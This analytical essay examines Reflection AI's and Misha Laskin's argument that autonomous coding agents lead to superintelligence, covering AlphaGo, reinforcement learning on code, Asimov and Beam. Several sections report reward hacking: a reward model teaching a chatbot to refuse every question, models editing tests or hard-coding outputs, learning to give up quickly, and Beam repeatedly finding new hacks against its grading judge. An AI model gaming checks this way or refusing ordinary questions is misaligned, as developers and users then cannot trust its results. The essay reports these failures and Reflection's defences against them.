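# Misha Laskin's argument that autonomous coding agents are the path to superintelligence

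## What Laskin claims and where the idea comes from

Misha Laskin is the co-founder and chief executive of Reflection AI, an artificial intelligence company in New York City. In 2025 he and his company argued that solving autonomous coding would open the way to superintelligence. Autonomous coding means that an AI system carries software work from the request to the finished result without a person steering each step. By superintelligence they mean an autonomous system that does most cognitive work on a computer and finds better ways of doing it. Their argument is partly about strategy, since it holds that a laboratory that wants machines to do all kinds of office and research work should begin with programming because what it achieves there will carry over.

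Laskin studied at Yale, took a doctorate in theoretical physics at the University of Chicago, and then started a company that forecast inventory for retailers. He told the physicist Steve Hsu, host of the podcast Manifold, that he dropped everything to teach himself machine learning after seeing AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. After a research post at Berkeley, he joined Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, and led the training of reward models for Google's language model Gemini. Ioannis Antonoglou, one of AlphaGo's engineers, worked with him on that project. The two left to found Reflection in March 2024, according to Kosner's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, a profile on the website of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia has invested in Reflection, so its pages are poor evidence that the founders are right, though they are good evidence of what the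 founders said.

### What AlphaGo did

Much of Laskin's case is an analogy with AlphaGo, which learned in two phases. DeepMind's engineers first trained a neural network to imitate human players' moves until it played fairly well. They then switched to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score (the reward), and learns to do more of what scored well. AlphaGo tried its own plans, was rewarded for winning, and became more likely to make the moves that led to wins. It also searched, following possible continuations many moves ahead and picking the best. Laskin still regards this combination of learning and search as the most profound idea in AI.

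A system that only imitates people has no particular reason to become much better than they are. Rewarding it for winning removes that limit, because the reward favours any move that works, even one no person has ever played. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Kosner puts the chance of a human choosing its 37th move in the second game at one in 10,000. Lee and much of the audience thought the move was a mistake, and its strength became clear only later in the game. Laskin saw move 37 as the sign that AlphaGo could find solutions people had not thought of.

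Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start out in a similar way. Developers train them on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which roughly means imitating everyone who has written on the internet, and then train them further to be useful. In Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, an interview from July 2024, Laskin said that the recipes for AlphaGo and Gemini were the same at a high level. The quality of the reward differed. A game of Go gives verifiable feedback, meaning a reward based on a check that a computer can run automatically. No such check exists for a good conversation, so developers train a reward model to predict whether people would judge an answer good, and use its predictions as the reward.

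Laskin worked on this at Google and was frank about how it goes wrong. Suppose the developers show the reward model many examples of a chatbot properly declining a sensitive question, and none of a chatbot properly answering one. The reward model may then give high scores to declining any question, and reinforcement learning will train the chatbot to stop answering questions at all. This is usually called reward hacking, which means that the system gets a high reward without doing what its designers meant the reward to measure. It also limits how much training is worth doing, because a system that trains long enough against a faulty score will learn the faults.

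AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, started from random play and became stronger than the original, but Laskin argued that imitation is still useful elsewhere. A game of Go ends fairly quickly with a clear winner, so even a beginner gets helpful feedback. On most tasks, a system that knows nothing never succeeds, so there is no success to reinforce until imitation has made it capable of succeeding sometimes.

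### Breadth without depth

Laskin uses "agent" to mean an AI system that reasons on its own and takes as many steps as it needs to reach a goal someone has set. In July 2024 he said the field had built two kinds of incomplete agent. AlphaGo had depth, meaning it could reliably finish a very complex task, but it could not play tic-tac-toe. Language models could handle almost any kind of request, which he called breadth, but they were unreliable on long tasks.

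He attributed the unreliability to accumulating errors. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95 percent per step, a twenty-step task succeeds only about 36 percent of the time. The formula underestimates the success rate of an agent that can notice and repair its own mistakes. But noticing and repairing mistakes is a separate skill, and Laskin complained that nobody had trained language models for it. The internet text they learn from contains little record of how people think through a long task step by step.

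Laskin proposed combining the two by using reinforcement learning to give a language model depth. He called the result a "universal agent", or sometimes "digital AGI" (for artificial general intelligence), and estimated that it was about three years away, around the middle of 2027. He argued that progress in language models still looked exponential to him, and that AlphaGo had reached expert level soon after experts thought such play was decades away. These reasons offer little support for a specific date. He gave Hsu a similar estimate in an interview recorded after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, saying he expected a language model to be superintelligent in "some meaningful areas of knowledge work" within a couple of years.

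Coding matters strikingly little in the July 2024 interview, given what Laskin argued later. Reflection was working on agents for the web, for code and for computer operating systems, and Laskin said the important thing was to show that one general recipe worked across all of them. According to the interviewer, Sonya Huang, coding agents at that time completed about 13 or 14 percent of the tasks on a standard test. Laskin thought this was a promising place to begin, because reinforcement learning can build on an agent's occasional successes, but he did not say that progress in coding would make the other kinds of agent possible.

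By 14 December 2024, Laskin's emphasis had shifted to coding as the way to build general agents, which were still his aim. His talk that day at the machine learning conference NeurIPS was titled *The Hard Thing About Training Autonomous Coding Models*, and its one-line abstract read "Building Superhuman General Agents".

### The essay of March 2025

Reflection AI's fullest statement of the claim is *A Path to Superintelligence*, an essay of about a page dated 7 March 2025. It is signed "Reflection Team", so it gives the company's position and not Laskin's alone, though he has defended the same view in interviews. The team defines superintelligence as above, uses move 37 as its example of discovering something better, and states its central belief that "solving autonomous coding will enable superintelligence more broadly".

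The team argues that building a fully autonomous coding system requires breakthroughs, such as advanced reasoning and iterative self-improvement, that "extend naturally to broader categories of computer work". Once a machine can plan, write and refine complex software, it says, similar capabilities "seamlessly transfer" to other tasks. The team then describes its past game-playing systems as narrow superintelligence and its language models as general intelligence. Reflection plans to build a superintelligent coding system first, then use "this blueprint" to expand to every other category of computer work.

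The essay gives no real argument for starting with code in particular. The same two sentences could be written about mathematics or running a business. The argument for code is in the interviews. The podcast Latent Space recorded one for the company's launch, and Summify's *Solve coding, solve AGI*, a machine-made summary of it, gives a reason that has nothing to do with rewards. People evolved to point at things and move them about, so a screen with a mouse suits them. Language models were trained on text, and code is text. Teaching them fine mouse movements would take a lot of noisy data, whereas code is a natural way for them to act. If that is right, a good coding agent can already operate other software, at least where the software can take instructions as code.

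In July 2025 Laskin went further, at least in paraphrase. TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI's Misha Laskin on Asimov* (2025) summarises him as treating coding as the "root-node problem" for building superintelligence. He has long used that phrase for a problem whose solution opens up many others. In the July 2024 interview, however, the root node was the universal agent, and coding was one of the branches.

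The strength of the claim also varies with who is stating it. PodRocket's *Ex‑DeepMind Researcher Misha Laskin on Enterprise Super‑Intelligence* (2025), which reproduces the description of another podcast episode from that July, calls coding the "fastest on-ramp", though the phrase is the show's. The fastest route could still be slow, or leave much of the work undone. Reflection makes the bolder claim that solving coding will enable the rest. Neither version makes coding the only route, so finding another would not refute Laskin.

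### The argument, step by step

Neither the essay nor the interviews lay out the full argument. The reconstruction below adds the premises the argument needs to be valid and gives the source of each step.

1. Language models have breadth: they can make a start on almost any kind of computer work. (Interviews.)
2. Reinforcement learning can take a system from such a start to beyond human skill, wherever there is a reliable reward. (Interviews, with AlphaGo as the precedent in the essay.)
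3. Software work offers a reliable reward, for whole jobs as well as for textbook exercises. (Supplied.)
4. So reinforcement learning on top of a language model can produce a superintelligent autonomous coding system. (From 1, 2 and 3. Building this system is step one of the essay's plan.)
5. The breakthroughs behind such a system extend to other kinds of computer work. (Essay.)
6. They extend to most kinds, and the resulting systems are superhuman there too. (Supplied.)
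7. So solving autonomous coding enables superintelligence in Reflection's sense. (From 4, 5 and 6. This is the essay's claim.)

Laskin would probably accept premise 3 in some form, though he has qualified it. He told Hsu that reasoning models work because mathematics and "textbook coding" come with large and varied pools of questions and checkable answers, and that practical work is harder to supply in that form. He had already said in the 2024 interview that a program "could pass some unit tests, but it can still be wrong" (a unit test is a small automatic check on one piece of a program). The essay omits the premise, but it matters because it gives code its advantage over other work. According to TBPN Digest, Laskin calls the verification of rewards the most fundamental bottleneck in all of AI, and if code does not ease that bottleneck, it is hard to see why one should begin there.

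Premise 5 is ambiguous. Researchers use "transfer" to mean that training on one kind of task improves performance on another, and the essay's phrase "seamlessly transfer" suggests that a model trained on software would also get better at, say, accounting. But the second step of the plan is to reuse a blueprint, which could mean only that Reflection would apply the same method to accounting, with new tasks, new tools and a new reward. This second reading is easier to believe but supports a much weaker conclusion. Reflection would have to find a reliable reward in every new field, and the attraction of code was that it seemed to have one already.

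Laskin's remarks to Hsu fit the blueprint reading better. He said that reinforcement learning couples a system to its training environment, so a system trained with particular tools masters them and "actually loses generality". He allowed that very general training in reasoning might carry over to some new tools, but this is far from seamless. The interview probably dates from within a few months of the essay.

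### The turn to open weights

In October 2025 Reflection raised $2 billion and announced a mission that sounded different. It would build frontier open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Adhimi reports in *Reflection raises $2B to build frontier open intelligence* that the company said it had applied its training platform to autonomous coding and would now extend it to general agentic reasoning, which sounds like step two of the March plan. But Reflection had not released anything that could be called a superintelligent coding system. Its first product, Asimov, launched in July 2025, answered engineers' questions about their company's code.

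Laskin's reasons for the change had little to do with coding. Reflection had been running its reinforcement learning on top of open models that others had built. In Kosner's profile, he says that the best open models were now Chinese and that a company selling to governments and regulated businesses could not credibly build on them, so Reflection would have to train its own from scratch. He also compares closed models to rented housing, where the landlord can raise the rent, and asks why a large bank would rent what may become its most important asset. TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI raises $2B to build the 'American DeepSeek'* (2025), a summary of an interview he gave that month, adds that the big American laboratories earn their money from closed models and so cannot make open ones their first priority.

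These arguments are about who should control AI and who will pay for it, and they are independent of the coding claim. If anything, the company's shift makes that claim less central to its business, since general models sold to banks and governments have to be good at many things, whether or not skill at one carries over to the others.

Laskin's public remarks in 2026 have mostly continued on this theme. In May, when Reflection became a model supplier to the US national laboratories under a Department of Energy programme, Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) quoted him as saying, "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model". The company still aims at superintelligence. Its research page in June 2026 said it was convinced that reinforcement learning at scale would lead to the next major advance in capability, but the statement did not mention code.

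Reflection unveiled Beam, its first open-weight model, on 5 October 2026. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the company released the weights on 16 October. *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026), an account of the unveiling, quotes Laskin, who again spoke about ownership: "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it’s open". Laskin does not withdraw the March 2025 claim in these remarks, but the clearest statements of it are still from that year. Coding remains prominent in Reflection's work. In a statement quoted in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026), the company recommended Beam for its performance on "coding and agentic tasks" and credited reinforcement learning for the low cost.

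## What would count as superintelligent coding

Reflection's plan begins with a "superintelligent autonomous coding system". The phrase could mean at least three things: autonomy (finishing software tasks without supervision), superhuman skill (doing them better than the best engineers), or discovery (finding solutions nobody had thought of).

Autonomy, superhuman performance and discovery don't always occur together. A compiler, which translates code into instructions for a processor, works unsupervised and far faster than any person, but it discovers nothing. An average engineer can handle routine jobs alone. A search program that needs an expert's help may still discover something new. AlphaGo had all three qualities within one game, which may be why the analogy with AlphaGo makes them seem inseparable.

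If "solving autonomous coding" only requires autonomy, a reliable system of ordinary competence would be enough, and nobody would need to train it past human skill. But then it is harder to see how solving coding would lead to superintelligence, which Reflection defines as including the ability to find better ways of working.

### Where Laskin means which

When Reflection launched in March 2025, Laskin mostly meant autonomy by superintelligent coding. According to Summify, he compared the coding assistants of the time to cruise control, because the engineer still did most of the work. Reflection wanted to build the equivalent of a self-driving vehicle, which would complete whole tasks with minimal supervision. His examples were refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), security patches and moving a company's infrastructure from one system to another. Competent engineers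 already know how to do these chores, which pile up in large engineering teams.

The comparison with cars is good because autonomy depends more on reliability than on brilliance. If an agent fails on one task in ten and nobody can predict which, an engineer has to check all ten, just as a driver using cruise control still has to watch the road.

Sequoia Capital, an investor in Reflection, says in *Partnering with Reflection* that the company's agents will not at first be "all-encompassing software engineers" and will take on well-scoped jobs from the backlog. It still calls them "superintelligent coding agents" when it imagines them working continuously in the background. Working continuously is useful, but it does not make an agent's skill superhuman.

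Laskin used superintelligence to mean superhuman skill when he told Steve Hsu on Manifold that AlphaGo "never stopped improving" and that ten or a hundred times the resources would have made it even more superintelligent. In that remark, superintelligence begins above the level of the best human and comes in degrees.

Laskin used "move 37" to mean a discovery. According to Summify, he suggested in the launch interview that a move 37 in code might be a better neural network design or a better kernel, a small routine that does heavy arithmetic on a graphics chip. The kernel is a good example because anyone can time one and see that it is faster, even if nobody yet understands why.

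Laskin told Hsu that he had seen nothing close to move 37 from language models. He said he had tried them on his doctoral thesis in quantum physics, which approximates the density of electrons in certain exotic states as a series of terms. The model he tried found the first two terms, which are textbook material, but however he put the question, it never found the third, which he had discovered himself. He expected new knowledge to come from strategies that an agent finds by accident during reinforcement learning.

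TBPN Digest reports that by July 2025 Laskin and Antonoglou were using move 37 as their internal standard for creativity, and that Laskin did not think solving olympiad problems or coding challenges met it.

### Asimov

Reflection's first product, Asimov, was more modest than any of this. Reflection presented the question-answering tool as a "code research agent", not as a generator of code. "We are in this kind of semi-autonomous phase", Laskin told *Wired*, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI’s autonomous coding agent Asimov learns from more than just code* (2025).

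The case for starting there rests on how engineers spend their time. In large codebases, they spend up to 70 percent of it understanding and designing code and only 10 percent writing it, according to Reflection AI's *Introducing Asimov*, which draws on earlier research into developers' working habits. Most competing products helped with the writing. Laskin complained that coding agents had "amnesia" because each session started from nothing, and he compared them to the film *50 First Dates*, in which a woman loses her memory every night. Antonoglou added that in big teams much of the knowledge is stored outside the code. An agent may well remove a strange-looking line if it has never seen the message explaining why the line must stay.

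Reflection AI concluded from this that superintelligent understanding of code is the prerequisite for superintelligent generation, "not the other way around". It is persuasive that generation depends on understanding, but ruling out the reverse seems too strict, because an agent that changes a program, runs it and sees what breaks also learns how the program works. People learn unfamiliar codebases in much the same way.

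Asimov took in whole codebases, design documents, GitHub discussions, chat messages and emails. When an engineer asked a question, many small agents called retrievers, each able to handle long text, searched this material for relevant passages. They passed these to one large reasoning agent, the combiner, which wrote the answer. The combiner therefore had much less to read, but it could not reason about a document that no retriever had returned. Engineers could also give Asimov facts to remember for the whole team, with controls on who could do this. Reflection had trained the underlying open models on human-labelled and synthetic data, according to The Decoder's *Reflection unveils Asimov*.

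Reflection evaluated Asimov in a blind test with maintainers of large open-source projects. They preferred its answers to those of Cursor Ask and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, 60 to 80 percent of the time, according to Sequoia Capital's *Reflection AI Launches Asimov*. Press reports instead gave 82 percent for Asimov and 63 percent for Claude Code with Sonnet 4. Those figures add up to more than 100 percent, so they cannot come from a single head-to-head vote. They may be the share of each product's answers that developers liked, which is roughly how SiliconANGLE describes them.

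*The Decoder* calls the survey internal and not independent, and Reflection's announcement does not say how many maintainers or questions it involved. A bigger limitation is that the test compared Asimov only with other products, not with engineers. The maintainers were the judges, and they presumably knew their own code at least as well as Asimov did. Winning this comparison is evidence that Asimov is a good product, but little evidence of superhuman skill. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Wired* that he liked the idea of drawing on broader data but considered it unproven. He also worried about an agent reading developers' private messages.

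### Superintelligence for one organization

Asimov came with a smaller goal, "organizational" superintelligence. According to the podcast description that PodRocket reproduces, Laskin argues that superintelligence sounds hand-wavy in general but becomes a tractable engineering problem at the scale of one company. The system would be an oracle with knowledge of every code repository, support ticket and passing remark as deep as that of the company's principal engineer.

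This is much less than what was promised in the March essay. The oracle covers only one company's knowledge, and the standard for depth is a very good human employee. Its coverage would be superhuman, since nobody at a large company knows all of the code and all of the reasons behind it. That would be valuable, but it is more like an excellent memory than like move 37. Sequoia Capital also used a human standard when it promised customers an agent "Superintelligent just like Jeff Dean would be on your team", referring to one of Google's most admired engineers.

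Laskin still held the larger aim. Reflection expected the oracle to later build software by itself, and TBPN Digest describes the company's research goal as making unexpected discoveries within real engineering work. But a company could build the complete oracle without achieving either.

The narrower goal fits Laskin's view of how to measure progress. Reflection AI (2025) described its core belief that real-world evaluations matter most, and planned to develop its research and product together, with feedback from users. In the launch interview, Laskin accepted that SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports in open-source projects, was useful, but he doubted that it represented what customers need. By July he was calling the chase for benchmark scores an "ego play". He argued that someone who does well in olympiads is not necessarily a great mathematician, and that training on olympiad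 problems gives no reason to expect skill at real mathematics. He would rather train against real work and accept lower scores. No Priors' *Asimov* (2025), another podcast description from that month, even says that superintelligence "in an academic sense" already exists, and that Laskin wants the next step to focus on users and their problems.

He has a point, because a laboratory that trains towards a fixed set of problems may get better at those problems and little else. But private work is hard for outsiders to check, and the Asimov survey illustrates the problem with a company evaluating its own work. Customers are also poor judges of discovery, since a user asked to rate code as strange as move 37 might reject it.

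### Three meanings, tested in 2026

The best case for autonomy is a set of proofs that Anthropic published in October 2026. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property, and it has historically taken experts years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods firm, and used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof covers every input specified in the theorem, including any that such testing would miss.

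The method began with existing tests, which software converted automatically into formal specifications, according to a Russian account, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then had to prove that no input up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 processor instructions needed roughly 600,000 lines, or more than 30 per instruction. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading structured documents, and prepared fixes for them.

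No team could review 180 million lines by hand, but none has to, because the proof checker Rocq rejects any step that does not follow. That is much closer to the self-driving vehicle than to cruise control. People still chose what to prove, though, and the goal was limited. The guarantees apply to 239 entry points into the libraries, in a model of one type of processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but a library could still return the wrong answer.

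Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) had reported an even longer stretch of independent work in September. Claude worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines in the programming language Lean, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had been working on the same formalization since 2024. Both projects are superhuman in speed and volume, but neither is a clear case of discovery, because Andrew Wiles had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995 and the library proofs established properties that engineers had chosen in advance.

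OpenAI's work on the Fourier transform is a much better candidate for discovery. The transform breaks a signal into its component frequencies, and software for audio, images and communications uses it constantly. For a signal of *n* samples, the standard fast method takes a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n*. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November it showed that, in a standard model of computation, about *n*√(log *n*) operations are enough and no method can use fewer. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) covers that result, which has a machine-checked proof.

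It is less clear whether this is a gain in coding. For a signal of about a million samples, log₂ *n* is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. If both formulas had the same constant in front, the new method would need about 4.5 times fewer operations. But these formulas leave out the constant, and a larger constant in the new method could cancel the advantage. Processors also spend much of their time moving data, which a count of arithmetic operations leaves out. Engineers would benefit only once someone writes a routine that runs faster than existing ones on signals of ordinary size.

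The result counts as a discovery in computer science as well as mathematics, because inventing algorithms is part of what the best programmers do. But it is not yet the kind of move 37 in code that Laskin described, whose value would be clear as soon as someone ran it. In his conversation with Hsu, Laskin guessed that physics and theoretical mathematics might change sooner than other fields.

Most programming involves neither proving theorems nor inventing algorithms, and the evidence about it is more ordinary. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was not obviously worse. Still, the number of pull requests is an imperfect measure of output, because developers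 told to produce more can split their work into smaller pieces.

According to a September 2026 article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. They found no matching increase in downloads.

Reflection's figures on how engineers spend their time suggest one reason. If writing code takes 10 percent of the work, a tool that made it instantaneous would multiply output by 1/(1 − 0.1), an increase of about 11 percent. Also eliminating the 70 percent spent on understanding and design would multiply output by 1/(1 − 0.8), or five. This estimate is rough, because saving hours may not increase releases proportionally and 70 percent was an upper figure. But it supports Laskin's decision to begin with understanding, and it implies that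 a system could write nearly all of a company's code and still leave most of the engineering undone. The downloads suggest a further limit, since even an agent that did all the engineering would not by itself give people a reason to want more software.

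## Whether code gives the feedback needed to pass human skill

The case for starting with code depends on software work having a reliable reward, as Go does. Laskin has come closest to saying that it does in his remark to Hsu about "textbook coding". In the July 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital, he used coding to illustrate the lack of a reliable reward, asking "What's the ground truth of whether this was done the right way?" Reflection's plainest statement on this point comes from a colleague of his. According to the conference's write-up of Aakanksha Chowdhery's talk *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Coding* (2025), coding offers "execution feedback", meaning that one can run the code and see what happens. The challenge, according to the write-up, is to turn occasional correct answers into reliable behaviour across a whole engineering workflow.

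### How an agent trains on code

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company made many of the tasks used to train Beam from changes that programmers had already made to real projects. An agent took the code as it stood before a change, installed whatever the program needed to run, and wrote a verifier, a script that runs tests. Reflection kept the task only if the verifier failed on the old code and passed once the programmers' change was in place, without anything else breaking.

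In training, the model received a description of the change and a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with a copy of the old code. It could read and edit files and run commands there. It made several attempts at each task. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2 percent took more than an hour. The verifier then tested the resulting code in a separate environment. In the simplest version, the reward is one if every test passes and zero otherwise.

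The trainer compares the model's attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, as the research firm SemiAnalysis explains. It then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the above-average attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in the others. The original version of this method, GRPO, also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Reflection used a method from the same family.

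If one attempt in eight passes, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so the successful attempt scores (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure scores −0.125/0.331, or about −0.38. The one success therefore counts as much as the seven failures together. Its score applies to the whole attempt, including any pointless steps. Over many attempts, the scores given to pointless steps should mostly cancel out, because such steps occur in failures too.

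If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, each reward equals the average, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why Laskin wants a model that already succeeds sometimes. Small differences in the model's accuracy per step have a large effect on how often it does. Under the formula for accumulating errors given earlier, an agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right completes a hundred-step task without a mistake about 37 percent of the time, and about 97 percent of groups of eight would contain at least one success. At 95 percent per step, the agent completes the task only 0.6 percent of the time, and fewer than 5 percent of groups would contain a success.

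Training can start from occasional success, as it did for one 72-billion-parameter open-weight model. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports raising the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench, from 11 to 39 percent. The training combined fine-tuning on selected attempts with later reinforcement learning, so not all of the gain can be attributed to reinforcement learning.

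The tasks also have to match the model's ability. Reflection started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million, dropping those that were too easy or too hard to teach Beam anything, as well as many faulty ones. Useful tasks also become too easy as the model improves. Beam could reliably solve only about 10 percent of its competitive programming problems at the start of training, but about 70 percent by the end. A laboratory that wants to keep improving its model therefore needs a continuing supply of harder problems with dependable checks, in addition to a computer that can run code.

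### Going beyond the programmers

A model can pass a coding test by any method, as it can win a game of Go. But most pass-or-fail tests reward an adequate solution as much as a brilliant one, so a model gains nothing by improving code that already passes. People had also already written solutions to the tasks that Reflection took from project histories. A model that passed every task might be faster and more reliable than those programmers, but it would not have solved anything they could not. In Go, by contrast, a program that plays against itself faces a stronger opponent whenever it improves.

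Some software has an open-ended measure of quality. A kernel can always be faster, so a reward based on speed can keep rising past the fastest kernel a person has written. Verifiers for some of Beam's command-line tasks measured running time. The argument that feedback can take agents past human skill is strongest for work like this, where the goal is to improve a number. It is weaker for an ordinary business application, where the customer mostly wants the program to do what was asked.

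Tests written with one solution in mind may also reject another that meets the description equally well. Reflection looked for this problem with an AI agent it called an ambiguity judge, which checked whether the tests required anything the description did not justify. Where practical, the agent wrote an alternative solution to show that the tests wrongly rejected it. This check matters for Laskin's hopes of a move 37 in code, because such tests are most likely to reject unfamiliar solutions.

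### How rewards go wrong

In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Laskin recommended an OpenAI paper on how language models exploit faulty reward models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to predict its scores. They then trained language models to score highly on the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the "true" score from the large model rose and then fell.

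For reinforcement learning, Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted the true score with the formula *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*), where *d* measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. At first the α term dominates and training raises the true score, which peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). If the formula kept holding, the entire gain would disappear at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times as far. A developer who watched only the smaller reward model's score would not see this decline.

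Laskin also argued that adding AlphaGo's search to a language model would be of little use while the reward was this easy to exploit. Similarly, a chess player who misjudges every position gains nothing by thinking ten moves ahead.

Tests have an important advantage over reward models: a confident explanation may raise a reward model's score, but it will not make a failing test pass. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, though. If a sorting function has only three tests, a program can pass them all by storing the three expected answers, without doing any sorting.

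The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that a model may change the tests, hard-code the expected outputs or exploit weaknesses in the grading software. Reflection graded code in a separate environment where the model could not tamper with the verifier, and removed later project history that might reveal the solution. For command-line tasks, it built an adversarial agent that tried to get full reward with wrong or incomplete work, and discarded every task on which the agent succeeded.

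Reflection also used a judge model to check attempts that passed their tests for signs of reward hacking, and flagged attempts lost their credit for being correct. It updated the judge's instructions during training because Beam kept discovering new hacks. The coding reward therefore still depended partly on a model's judgment. This is sounder than relying on a reward model alone, since an attempt must pass real tests first. But a strong enough agent might learn to satisfy both the tests and the judge without solving the task, which is the problem Laskin described in 2024.

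Reflection also penalised unnecessary tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces, to make Beam cheaper to run. Antonoglou told Marshall that if a team does this naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task". The arithmetic above suggests how this could happen. If all eight attempts fail but shorter ones lose fewer points, their rewards are no longer equal, and the update reinforces the shortest failure. The model can then learn to give up quickly. According to Antonoglou, a very large amount of reinforcement learning taught Beam to be brief and still solve the task.

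Code can also pass genuine tests and still be unfinished. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38 percent of the tasks, but METR found none of it ready to merge. The usual faults were missing tests, poor documentation and low code quality. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the figures are out of date. The difference between passing tests and being ready to merge still matters for training, because a reward based only on the maintainers' tests does not encourage code that other people can maintain. A laboratory can add checks for these faults, but many of the checks will again depend on judgement.

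### Whether reinforcement learning has a ceiling

Laskin told Kosner that reinforcement learning is the most scalable form of AI, and that there's "basically no ceiling that we know of". He might mean that scores keep rising with more training. For superintelligence, though, it matters more whether training can lead a model to solutions it could never have found before.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen, Rui Lu and colleagues argued that the training methods of the time did not give models reasoning abilities that the original models lacked. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, on coding as well as mathematics, and varied how many tries each model had at a problem. The trained models did better with one try, but with enough tries the original models solved more problems.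 For example, an original model that solves a problem once in fifty tries on average has about a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, while a trained model that has settled on a different approach may never solve it.

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made models more likely to use solutions they could already reach. If so, it could still produce much of what Laskin calls depth, since an agent that succeeds every time is far more useful than one that succeeds once in fifty. But it would be a poor way to find new strategies like AlphaGo's move 37.

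Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA reached a different conclusion by training for much longer, a method they called ProRL. *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the extra steps expanded the range of reasoning problems a model could solve, but that after thousands of steps progress stalled and performance sometimes got worse. The researchers then increased the number of attempts at each problem to hundreds, and they report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving where ProRL had plateaued.

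NVIDIA says more attempts help because they make the training signal less noisy. They also make rare successes easier to catch. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of eight attempts has only about an 8 percent chance of containing a success, while a group of 300 has about a 95 percent chance. So the plateau seems to have come at least partly from the training procedure, which is good evidence that the 2025 result is not a fixed limit. But this training still can't teach a model to solve a problem it never solves by chance, and results from a model this small are weak evidence of what the largest ones will do.

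Other companies have reported continuing gains. Cognition, which makes coding agents, reports in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that its coding model improved as training continued, but also began to overthink and to check its own work excessively. Microsoft AI (2026) describes "long, log-linear performance improvement" from reinforcement learning on its MAI-Thinking-1 model. Log-linear improvement has no mathematical ceiling, but each equal gain requires multiplying the amount of training. If each doubling of training added two points to a score, ten points would take 32 times as much training. A laboratory could therefore run out of money or good tasks long before it reached a ceiling.

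### Beam as Reflection's own trial

Beam is the best evidence of what Reflection can do with this approach. The company trained it with reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 NVIDIA GB300 chips, using roughly seven million chip-hours. Beam made more than 100 million attempts, about a hundred per task, but the tasks included mathematics, science and other work as well as coding. Marshall reports that Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those for evaluations and experiments.

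The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that capabilities improved with "no sign of a plateau". On DeepSWE, a benchmark of original software engineering tasks, Beam solved 35 percent of the tasks on its first try when training was 79 percent complete, and 41 percent at the end. Reflection introduced a harder set of software tasks between those two measurements, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the new tasks rather than additional training. Four weeks without a plateau supports Laskin's confidence but cannot show that the gains would continue for another year.

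Beam also fits his idea of starting with a model that already has some competence. Before its final stages of training, it solved 49.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, and the finished model solved 81.6 percent. The figures give only a rough idea of the improvement because they come from different test set-ups and the later training included imitation as well as reinforcement learning.

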